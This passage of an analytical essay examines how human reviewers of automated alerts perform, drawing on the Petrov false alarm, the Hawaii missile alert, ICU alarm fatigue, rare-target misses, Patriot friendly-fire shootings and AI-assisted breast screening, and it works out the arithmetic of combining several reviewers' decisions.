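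Russia Matters adds that the Soviet ground radars showed no attack, but this was weak evidence of a false alarm. Forden and colleagues say that the radars could give perhaps 15 minutes' warning and the satellites perhaps 30, so the radars would also have shown nothing in the first 10 minutes of a real attack. The small number of missiles was better evidence, although the same reasoning would have led Petrov to dismiss a real launch of five missiles, whether accidental or deliberate.

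He phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. After 23 minutes without an explosion, he knew he had been right. Thirty years later he told the BBC that the odds had been 50-50 and that he had never been sure. If he was that uncertain at the time, he left important information out of his report. His superiors might have acted quite differently if he had said that he doubted the attack was real but couldn't rule it out.

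Forden and colleagues think that high clouds over an American missile base in Montana reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's sensors, and that more launches seemed to appear as different clouds caught the light. If so, the five alerts had a single cause, and the later ones added almost no evidence of an attack beyond the first.

### Whether a different answer would have led to a launch

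Whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war depends on what the Soviet leadership would have done if he had confirmed the attack. He is usually credited with preventing one, and NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* says that his decision may have done so. Many people take the story as proof that a person belongs between the alarm and the response.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, thinks the Soviet Union would not have launched. On the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), he praises Petrov's judgment but argues that people wrongly assume the Soviet Union shared the American policy of launching on warning. Soviet planners expected to absorb an attack and retaliate with what survived. A satellite warning could at most have led the General Staff and the political leaders to issue a preliminary command readying the forces to retaliate. In the 1980s the country was also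 building the ability to launch while an attack was still under way, but even then, Podvig says, it would have waited for nuclear explosions on its own soil.

Podvig also points out that Petrov was not the only check. The computer automatically sent the alarm up the chain, where three higher command centers, ending with the General Staff, would have assessed it. The people there could have reasoned as Petrov did. "Nobody attacks anyone with five missiles," Podvig said in Business Insider's *Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer 'saved' the world from nuclear war* (2018).

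Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, disagreed. The National Security Archive (2019) describes him as a persistent and well-informed critic of keeping missiles on hair-trigger alert. Blair thought that Soviet leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated if their officers had told them an attack was under way. Petrov's recollection gives this some support, since he told the BBC that nobody would have disputed a report of an attack. Podvig has also been less certain in the past. In 2000 he, Forden and Postol called the launch arrangements of the time "unclear" and treated the automatic relay of the alarm as only a possibility.

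Podvig has the stronger case. He describes particular procedures and explains what the satellites were for if not to trigger a launch. Blair's outcome would have required every stage above Petrov to believe in a five-missile attack and the leaders to abandon their own procedure. But frightened leaders might not have followed procedure, and Podvig himself says that nobody knows what would have happened. Even a preliminary command would have removed one of the steps between a false alarm and a war.

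If Podvig is right about the automatic relay, Petrov could add his opinion to the alarm but could not stop it, so he was not a filter in the sense of the arithmetic above. In that case, much of the country's protection came from the later stages and from a policy of waiting.

If Podvig is wrong, the story is hardly reassuring about human review, since by Petrov's account the outcome depended on who was on duty. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education and that his colleagues, trained to obey orders, would have raised the alarm.

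### The Hawaii missile alert

On January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, although no missile was coming and no sensor had detected one. The false alarm began with the person at the last step before the warning went out. Calculations that treat this person only as a filter for incoming alarms leave out the false alarms that the person can start.

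*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the preliminary findings of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The state's emergency agency had been running frequent missile drills, often without notice. On the morning of the false alert, the night shift supervisor started a drill just as the day shift took over. He phoned the warning officers and played a recording that imitated US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would report a real missile. The day supervisor thought the drill was only for the outgoing staff and was not there to oversee it.

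The recording began and ended with the word "exercise" repeated three times. It also included the sentence "This is not a drill", contrary to the drill's script. Three warning officers heard the recording over a speaker. The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that he had heard "This is not a drill" but not "exercise", and so had believed the attack was real. The other two understood that it was a drill.

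He chose the live alert from a menu that listed tests and live alerts together. The software then displayed a prompt, worded the same for tests and live alerts, asking whether he was sure he wanted to send "this Alert". A prompt like this might stop someone who had picked the wrong item by accident, but this officer was sure he wanted to send the alert, and he clicked yes.

The officer's checklist, reproduced in the state's own inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), encouraged speed. Sending the alert was the third of 20 steps, to be done within five minutes, and neither of the first two steps was to check the message with anyone. The inquiry also records that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before.

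FCC staff could not interview the officer, and in January they said they could not fully judge whether he had believed the attack was real. By April, the agency had accepted that he did, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* (2018).

The staff discovered the mistake almost at once. The alert went out at 8:07, the officer's own phone sounded at 8:08, and by 8:09 the agency's director was telling the governor that the alert was false. According to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018), the first official correction on social media came 13 minutes after the alert. The correction sent through the alert systems reached phones and televisions at 8:45, after 38 minutes.

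Almost all of that delay was response time. The staff canceled the alert at 8:12, which stopped the systems from repeating it but did not notify the public. They had no correction message ready, and at 8:27 they met to discuss how to send one. At 8:30 they called the federal emergency agency, whose approval they wrongly thought they needed. The call settled that question in 45 seconds, and writing and sending the message took most of the remaining time. Oliveira found that the agency's planners had already identified the need for an all-clear message, and that having one ready would have avoided the delay.

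The FCC concluded in its final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, that Hawaii's emergency management agency had no procedure to prevent one person from mistakenly sending a missile alert and did not require a second officer to confirm it. In a review for the governor, *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report*, Hara (2018) adds that the software had no feature to enforce such a check. Hara also says "not all shifts" required two people, which suggests some shifts had made their own rule.

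In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee on the FCC's behalf that a second signature would have prevented the alert, because only one employee thought the threat was real. The argument is convincing here because the other officers heard the same recording and understood it, but a second signature would not have helped if the recording had misled them too.

The agency soon required two authorized officers to sign in and validate every message, whether a test or a real alert, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). The agency also wrote a correction message in advance, asked its software supplier to separate tests from live alerts more clearly, suspended missile drills and dismissed the officer who had sent the false alert. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018)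 reports that the FCC recommended two-person validation to other emergency agencies for all tests and for any alert affecting a large share of the population. In a real attack, the rule would also let either officer delay or block a true warning.

### Why famous cases cannot measure accuracy

Tyler and Petrov reasoned in much the same way. Each discounted a striking signal because it did not fit what he expected. Tyler expected friendly planes, and Petrov expected any real attack to involve far more missiles. Tyler was wrong and Petrov was right, but the outcomes alone don't show that Petrov's method was better or how often reviewers in general are right.

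To measure a reviewer's performance, an analyst needs both r, the share of real alerts the reviewer passes on, and s, the share of false alerts the reviewer passes on. Petrov's decision provides no information about r, because there was no attack to detect, and very little about s. A reviewer who correctly dismisses 95% of false alerts would have dismissed this one with probability 0.95, and a reviewer who tosses a coin would have done so with probability 0.5. The dismissal is therefore only 1.9 times as likely from the good reviewer as from the coin-tosser, and a reviewer who dismisses every alert would have made it with probability 1.

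A longer record would help, but only slowly. A reviewer who forwards 10% of false alerts has about a 4% chance of correctly dismissing 30 in a row, so even a run that long would not rule out that error rate.

Nobody has published that longer record for Soviet missile warning. Podvig says in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces that false alarms "happened all the time". Officers presumably dismissed most of them, and historians have no reason to write about a routine dismissal. Suppose the reviewer in the opening example became known for two decisions, wrongly dismissing one real danger and correctly dismissing one dramatic false alert. Readers would see one failure and one success, but not the other 949 correct dismissals or the 9 real alerts passed on. The two stories would be the same if the reviewer had correctly dismissed only 500 false alerts instead of 950.

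Existing records often leave out the reviewer's judgment. At Fort Shafter, a soldier kept a history of the aircraft positions that appeared on the board, but the positions do not show how the officer on duty interpreted them. Petrov's decision, the best-known correct dismissal of an alarm, was also badly documented at the time. Investigators criticized him for failing to write down the details as events unfolded, and the BBC reports that he received a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook.

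For the Hawaii case, there is at least a count of successes, since Oliveira found that the warning staff had practiced the missile checklist successfully 26 times. Treating the false alert as one failure in 27 independent tries gives an error rate of about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1% to 19%. Even this wide interval understates the uncertainty, because different people ran the drills in different ways and the agency could not say which shifts had practiced. The estimate also covers only false alerts, not how often the staff would fail to send a warning about a real missile.

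To measure s, an organization has to record every alert and decision, then check a random sample of the dismissals against what actually happened. Where real dangers occur often enough, it can estimate r from the same checks. For an event as rare as a nuclear attack, it can estimate r only by giving reviewers simulated alerts, which has the same weakness as the LaSalle drills.

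## How frequent false alarms change a reviewer's judgment

A reviewer's accuracy also depends on the alerts they have been handling. People respond more slowly to a detector that is usually wrong and miss more dangers when dangers are rare. They also lose concentration over a long shift and sometimes accept a wrong alert from a machine they trust.

These changes in judgment can cancel the benefit of a more sensitive detector. Suppose a detector flags 90% of real incidents and the reviewer passes on 90% of those alerts, so 81% of incidents are reported. Engineers then lower the detector's threshold so that it flags 95%. If the extra false alarms lead the reviewer to pass on only 85% of real alerts, the share of incidents reported falls slightly, to about 80.8%. The harm from a false alarm therefore includes any decline in how well the reviewer handles later alerts, as well as the time spent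 on it.

### Alerts in intensive care

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alert from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco. The monitors issued more than 2.5 million alerts in 31 days. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every 8 minutes.

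Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alerts for six abnormal heart rhythms, using all seven electrical traces of the heartbeat along with blood pressure and oxygen readings. They found that 88.8% were false. One patient accounted for 45% of all the alerts, because the heartbeat signal was weak in six of the traces and the software did not make full use of the seventh. Even if every alert from that patient was false, about 80% of the others were false too.

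The share of alerts that were false varied by type, from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for one kind of slow rhythm. Even true alerts seldom required treatment. The monitors issued about 3,500 alerts for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, not counting 334 true alerts from a patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Of the 3,500, 168 were true. Only 12 of those were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, the minimum for treatment under the guidelines that Drew and colleagues used, and all 12 episodes were life-threatening.

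Staff who hear this many false or unimportant alerts may stop noticing them, or silence them without checking the patient. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue or alert fatigue. Drew and colleagues describe a death that the press reported in 2010, in which a monitor repeatedly signaled a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing the alarm, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. Their own study counted alerts and did not measure how nurses responded to them.

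### Slower responses after false alarms

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital. When a potentially critical alert came while no clinician was in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to look in on the patient. They also counted how many alerts from that patient's monitor in the previous two hours had needed no action. The table shows how many minutes passed before nurses had responded to half of the potentially critical alerts, and to three-quarters of them.

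| Alerts needing no action in the previous 2 hours | Intensive care, half | Intensive care, three-quarters | Ward, half | Ward, three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

In intensive care, the median response time rose tenfold, although the highest group contained only 27 alerts. On the ward, the median did not rise steadily, but the slow responses became much slower. In a statistical model fitted to all the response times, the increase in intensive care was smaller, from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes, and the time on the ward rose from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes.

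Alert fatigue would explain this pattern, but so would workload, since nurses with sicker patients get more alerts and have less time. Bonafide and colleagues studied too few nurses to separate the two explanations. Their later study of 38 nurses suggests that workload matters. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes and nurses with several took 10.6 minutes.

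The nurses in the later study still paid attention to alerts, responding in 1.2 minutes to those for lethal heart rhythms and in 10.4 minutes to others. Becker's Hospital Review reports that only 50 of the study's 11,745 alerts needed action. With so few real dangers, it makes sense to respond quickly to the most serious alerts and more slowly to the rest, as long as the type of alert is a good guide to the danger.

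Without such a guide, people may respond in a way that wastes the information in the alerts. Bonafide and colleagues cite a 1995 laboratory study by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton on probability matching, the tendency to respond to about the same share of alerts as are real. If 10% of alerts are real and a reviewer responds to a random 10% of all alerts, the reviewer catches on average only a tenth of the real dangers.

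### Acting on alerts and relying on silence

Psychologists distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is assuming that a detector's silence means safety. False alarms are a reason to doubt alerts, and misses are a reason to doubt silence. If people judged alerts and silence separately, they could safely ignore anything left unflagged by a detector that never missed, however many false alarms it raised.

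Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people keep compliance and reliance separate. They had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of 80 trials, each lasting 30 seconds. One group had no help. A second had a spoken alert system that made no errors. A third group's system flagged all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

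In the table, d′ measures how well the students distinguished failures from safe readings, and a higher number is better.

| Type of alert | Seconds to respond to a true alert | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 (comparable trials) | 3.03 |
| Always right | 0.41 | 3.20 |
| Many misses | 0.37 | 2.61 |
| Many false alarms | 1.69 | 2.04 |

Students who heard many false alarms took four times as long to respond to a true alert as those whose alert was always right. They were also worse at detecting failures than students with no help. So the false alarms did more than raise the students' threshold for acting. A higher threshold alone would not have changed d′, which measures how well a person can tell a failure from normal operation.

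For this group, silence always meant that the gauge was safe. Yet in the silent periods they followed the moving target less accurately than the students with the perfect alert, and Dixon and colleagues infer that they kept checking the gauge. An earlier eye-tracking study of simulated drone flights, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), found that false alarms drew attention to the gauges, but it had too little data for a firm conclusion. One possible reason is that people notice false alarms more than misses and come to distrust the whole detector. The extra alerts may also have interrupted the participants.

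The experiment had about eight students per group and lasted under an hour, so its figures may not apply to professionals. But even in the group that heard the most false alarms, 56% of alerts were real, compared with 11% of the hospital rhythm alerts in San Francisco.

### Missing dangers because they are rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even with no false alarms to discourage them. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Targets can be even rarer in real screening. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) put their rate well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage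 checks.

When targets are rare, people seem to demand stronger evidence before reporting one and to give up sooner when they do not find one. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity typically reduces false alarms as well as hits, which fits a higher threshold. Raising the threshold is partly sensible. By the rule given earlier, if the base rate falls from 50% to 1% and the consequences of each kind of error stay the same, the evidence should be 99 times as strong. But people who give up sooner also collect less evidence.

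Some misses may come from answering too quickly. In one set of simple displays, people who could correct their last answer caught many of their mistakes. The chance to correct answers did not remove the effect when volunteers searched realistic X-ray images of luggage.

Radiologists showed a similar pattern, missing more cancers when cancer was rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. They added them slowly enough that only about 1% of all the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in a session of about three hours and missed 12%. Their false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance.

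The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. No patient's treatment depended on the answers in the session, and Evans and colleagues argue that this would, if anything, have made the radiologists less motivated. But the radiologists also knew the session was a test, which may have made them search harder.

A higher threshold may not explain the whole difference. Under the standard bell-curve model, if the radiologists had only raised their threshold enough to cut false alarms from 27% to 20%, they would still have found about 83% of the cancers in the clinic, but they found 70%. With only 50 cancers, that gap is uncertain, and Evans and colleagues cite laboratory work by Gur in which making abnormal images rarer did not change how well readers told them from normal ones.

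Whatever the cause, a test in which half the cases are real can make reviewers look better than they are. By these figures, an organization using such a test would expect its reviewers to miss about 1 in 8 real dangers, but in daily work they would miss about 3 in 10. Adding known cases to ordinary work at a low rate, as Evans and colleagues did, gives a fairer estimate.

The low-prevalence effect has also appeared in other practical tasks. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found it in newly trained baggage screeners, in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that drivers are more likely to miss road hazards when hazards are rare. The evidence from professionals is therefore stronger for this effect than for the effects of false alarms on compliance and reliance.

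A reviewer who regularly sees common dangers may still miss a rare kind. In an airport-screening phone game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly. The only one that increased detection of rare targets was giving people short bursts of trials with many targets and feedback on their answers, but this also raised false alarms, as a lower threshold would.

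When a category is vague, rarity can have the opposite effect, and people widen the category as clear examples become rarer. Someone looking for threatening messages, for example, might start to count merely rude ones. Cox contrasts this effect, called prevalence-induced concept change, with the rare-target effect, and examines the role of feedback. Many reviewers seldom get feedback because nobody tells them whether the alerts they dismissed were real.

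### Losing attention over a long watch

Someone monitoring a live display can miss a brief signal while their attention is elsewhere, and they can't look again as they could with a still image. Evans and colleagues note that laboratory volunteers miss more of these signals when they are infrequent. People's minds wander during long stretches with little to find.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and measured how often participants' minds wandered. They attribute most missed rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, telling reviewers how harmful a miss is may not help much, because the problem is partly inattention and not only a badly chosen threshold. But they measured mind wandering and did not manipulate it, so the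 evidence that it causes misses is weaker than the evidence that rarity does.

In the hospital study reported by HealthExec, nurses' response times rose by 15% with each hour of the shift. If the increases compound, response time doubles in about five hours. The researchers treat hours worked as a measure of physical and mental fatigue, but as a shift goes on nurses also learn more about their patients and may build up a backlog of other work. Nurses also move around and do many tasks, so the result is not direct evidence about someone who watches a screen for hours.

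### Trusting a wrong alert

People can also trust a detector too much, because checking seems pointless after a long run of correct results. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after such a run. They distinguish automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice, from complacency, in which they fail to notice that advice is missing. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) write in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention.

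Even people who expect false alarms sometimes believe them. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, distrust slowed down the students who heard many false alarms, but they still wrongly reported a failure in 35% of the trials with a false alarm. They did so in only 8% of the trials in which the gauge was safe and there was no alert.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating Patriot air defense missiles shot down two allied aircraft. In March, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. If the classification had been right, the missile could have been heading for the crew's own battery, leaving them little time to check. They fired and hit the jet, killing both airmen aboard.

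According to British Ministry of Defence findings reported by FlightGlobal (2004), the Tornado's identification equipment, which signals that an aircraft is friendly, had probably lost power, although the equipment seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working. The Patriot battery was operating autonomously because of a problem with its communications equipment. The ministry blamed the criteria for classifying targets, the rules for opening fire and the battery crew's training.

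On April 2, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Another FlightGlobal (2004) article describes a third incident, in which a Patriot system targeted an American F-16 and the F-16 fired on the system's radar. The Patriots also apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. By that count, 9 of the 11 targets they destroyed were hostile, which could easily encourage trust in the system.

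The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated the shootings. SpaceNews reports that the board concluded the Patriots had too much autonomy and their operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets. The board also found that the systems for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, which it called "not exactly a surprise" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*).

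The shootings show that trained soldiers can act on a wrong classification, but not that the soldiers were complacent. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues argue in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009) that complacency is often the wrong explanation when people appear to rely too much on a computer. The Tornado's identification signal was probably missing, and the Patriot crew's rules and training were at fault. According to SpaceNews, the forces in Iraq also could not combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Giving the operators a greater role would have helped only if they had also had an independent way to check what the system showed them.

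## What a second reviewer adds

An organization that doubts one reviewer's judgment can add a second. The rule for combining their decisions determines whether the second reviewer reduces misses or false alarms.

### Three rules for combining decisions

Let x be the probability that a reviewer passes on an alert. As in the earlier example, x is 0.9 for a real alert and 0.05 for a false one. Suppose the reviewers' errors are independent, so that one reviewer's mistake about an alert doesn't make another's more likely.

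If both of two reviewers must agree to pass an alert on, it gets through with probability

x × x = x²

If either reviewer can pass it on alone, it fails only when both dismiss it, which happens with probability (1 − x)². It therefore gets through with probability

1 − (1 − x)² = 2x − x²

If two of three must agree, there are three ways for exactly two to approve, each with probability x²(1 − x), and one way for all three to approve, with probability x³. The total is

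3x²(1 − x) + x³ = 3x² − 2x³

The table applies these formulas to the earlier 10 real and 1,000 false alerts. The last column shows how many reviews are needed if reviewers stop once the outcome is settled. Under the two-of-three rule, for example, the third reviewer sees an alert only when the other two disagree.

| Rule | Real alerts passed on | False alerts passed on | Share that is real | Reviews |
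|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% (9) | 5% (50) | 15% | 1,010 |
| Both must agree | 81% (8.1) | 0.25% (2.5) | 76% | 1,069 |
| Either suffices | 99% (9.9) | 9.75% (97.5) | 9% | 1,961 |
| Two of three | 97.2% (9.7) | 0.725% (7.3) | 57% | 2,117 |

Compared with a single reviewer, requiring both reviewers to agree stops 47.5 false alerts but loses 0.9 real ones, and letting either reviewer pass an alert on has the opposite effect. The sizes match because each rule changes the chance that an alert is passed on by x(1 − x), where x is the chance that one reviewer passes it on. Either reviewer should therefore be able to pass an alert on if a miss is worse than about 53 false responses. Otherwise, both should have to agree.

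The two-of-three rule reduces both misses and false responses. Leaving aside the reviewers' time, it is the best of the rules here when a miss is between about 3 and 500 times as bad as a false response. But it reduces both only if each reviewer passes on more than half of the real alerts and fewer than half of the false ones. If each reviewer recognized only 40% of real alerts, at least two of the three would pass on just 35%.

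### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Economists have studied the same problem in firms and governments, where managers sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organizing fallible people. In a hierarchy, a lower level sends the projects it approves to a higher level, which can still reject them. In a polyarchy, any unit can approve a project by itself. If two reviewers each independently approve a project with probability x, a hierarchy accepts it with probability x² and a polyarchy with probability 2x − x². A hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. Which structure is better depends on what share of projects are good and how much harm each kind of error does.

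The American missile warning chain is a hierarchy, because people at several levels can stop a false alarm before it leads to a launch. Hawaii's emergency agency worked like a polyarchy, in which one person's approval is enough to act, until it adopted its two-person rule.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the comparison to committees that require a set number of approvals, such as two of three. All members of a committee consider the same projects, but the higher level of a hierarchy sees only what the lower level passed. Under the agreement rule, the second reviewer in the table's example sees only the 59 alerts that the first passed on. If either reviewer can approve and they work in turn, the second reviewer sees 951 dismissed alerts, only one of which is real. The experiments on rare targets suggest that people would miss more real alerts when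 they are this rare, so the 99% figure is probably too high for reviewers who work in this order. Mixing the dismissed alerts with new ones would help, but it would require more reviews.

In principle, enough fallible decision-makers, suitably arranged, can decide perfectly as long as their decisions are better than random, according to *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). If five of the reviewers in the example check each alert and three must approve it, 99.1% of real alerts and 0.12% of false ones get through. Even reviewers who recognize only 40% of real alerts would suffice if there were enough of them and the required share of approvals were between 5% and 40%.

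Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, compares this with an engineering theorem about building reliable systems from unreliable parts. He points out that complete reliability requires infinitely many parts, and therefore infinite cost. Another obstacle is that these calculations assume each new person's errors are independent of everyone else's.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

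Reviewers' errors are correlated when a mistake by one makes the same mistake by another more likely. Shared information is one cause, since two officers looking at the same faulty satellite data may both see a launch, however careful they are. Shared training can lead people to overlook the same unfamiliar danger, and a reviewer who knows a colleague's opinion may adopt it.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that for a share c of alerts all the reviewers make the same decision, as if they were one person, and that they decide independently about the rest. The probability that an alert gets through is then

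c × x + (1 − c) × (the probability if errors are independent)

For two reviewers, c is also the ordinary correlation between their decisions. Each cell below gives the share of real alerts passed on, then the share of false alerts passed on.

| c | Both must agree | Either suffices | Two of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81%, 0.25% | 99%, 9.75% | 97.2%, 0.725% |
| 0.2 | 82.8%, 1.2% | 97.2%, 8.8% | 95.8%, 1.6% |
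| 0.5 | 85.5%, 2.6% | 94.5%, 7.4% | 93.6%, 2.9% |
| 1 | 90%, 5% | 90%, 5% | 90%, 5% |

With a correlation of only 0.2, nearly five times as many false alerts pass the agreement rule. At a correlation of 1, every rule gives the same result as one reviewer, so the other reviewers' time is wasted.

Breast screening provides some evidence from practice. In many European programs, two radiologists read every mammogram, and disagreements go to arbitration to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* covers 257,671 mammograms from the Region of Southern Denmark between 2014 and 2018. The first reader alone caught 63.7% of cancers with a false-alarm rate of 2.2%, while the full process caught 73.9% with a rate of 2.1%.

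If the second reader was as good as the first and their errors were independent, at least one of them would have flagged 87% of the cancers. Correlated errors may not explain the whole shortfall, because arbitration may also have dismissed some cancers that one reader had flagged. Treating the arbitrator as a third independent reader of the same skill gives a closer comparison. The two-of-three formula then predicts that the process would catch 70% of cancers and recall only 0.14% of healthy women. The actual false-alarm rate was about 15 times as high. The most likely reason is that a harmless shadow that looks suspicious to one radiologist also looks suspicious to another, although arbitrators who preferred to recall doubtful cases would also have raised the rate.

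The readers probably missed some of the same cancers too. The study counted cancers diagnosed within two years of the mammogram, and adding readers doesn't help find a tumor that the image doesn't show.

Organizations can do more about deference than about ambiguous images. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a program acted as an independent third reader, and the radiologists did not see its results. If it gave a mammogram a high enough score, the case went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Clinicians who do see a program's advice can repeat its mistakes. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews studies in which readers became much less accurate when the program's suggestions were wrong, and in which even doctors trained to use AI followed bad advice. He rates this evidence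 as weaker than the evidence that AI helps with detection, because it comes from small or non-randomized studies.

### Sagan's warning about redundancy

Adding a reviewer can also change how everyone else behaves. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, American experts called for more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons.

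Adding a second reviewer can make a system less safe in three ways. The first is common-mode error, in which one failure defeats all the safeguards together. For example, an extra guard might be a thief's accomplice who knows how to get around the others. The second is social shirking, in which each person makes less effort because others are on duty. The third is overcompensation, in which an organization that feels safer takes more risks.

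All three have counterparts in alert review. Each additional person who can send a public warning alone makes a mistaken warning more likely. If ten reviewers each independently approve 5% of false alerts and one approval is enough, 40% of false alerts get through. Reviewers may skim alerts that a colleague will also read. Engineers who trust the reviewers may also lower the detector's threshold until the extra alerts use up the time the second reviewer was meant to add.

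Shirking would cancel the whole benefit of a second reviewer only if people became much worse at the job. When either reviewer can pass an alert on, two reviewers catch fewer real dangers than one careful reviewer only if each catches less than 68% of them, instead of 90%. When both must agree, each may approve alerts without checking them. Two such reviewers let through more false alerts than one careful reviewer only if each passes on more than 22% of them, instead of 5%.

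People do sometimes relax their checking that much. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004), a reply to Sagan, describes two pilots who were each supposed to confirm the identity of some helicopters. The second pilot could not see them clearly and reported only that there were two. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly. The procedure required two identifications, but the pilots treated the second pilot's count as one of them. The example supports Sagan and suggests a remedy, which is to have each reviewer state what they checked and concluded before hearing from the other.

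Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tested Sagan's ideas by simulating a simple security system as its managers added guards. The results supported two of the three mechanisms, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that, under its assumptions, a mechanism would be enough to make a system worse, but not how strong the mechanism is among real guards or reviewers.

Sagan's argument establishes that there is a risk, but only measurements can show how large it is. The Danish figures are encouraging because the second reader and arbitration caught more cancers without raising the false-alarm rate. But the first readers knew that a colleague would also look. If that made them less careful, a radiologist reading alone would have caught more than 63.7% of the cancers, and the second reader added less than the comparison suggests. To find out, researchers would have to assign cases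 at random to single or double reading.

### The MASAI trial

A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) did this for a program that used a second radiologist for only some mammograms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, the program gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

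About 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That implies an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a 45% reduction, close to the 44% the trial recorded.

The table combines results from Gommers and colleagues with earlier reports from the trial that Sánchez summarizes. The false-positive rates come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.

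| | AI and one or two readers | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Healthy women recalled | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught by screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) without increasing false alarms, and it took far less of the radiologists' time.

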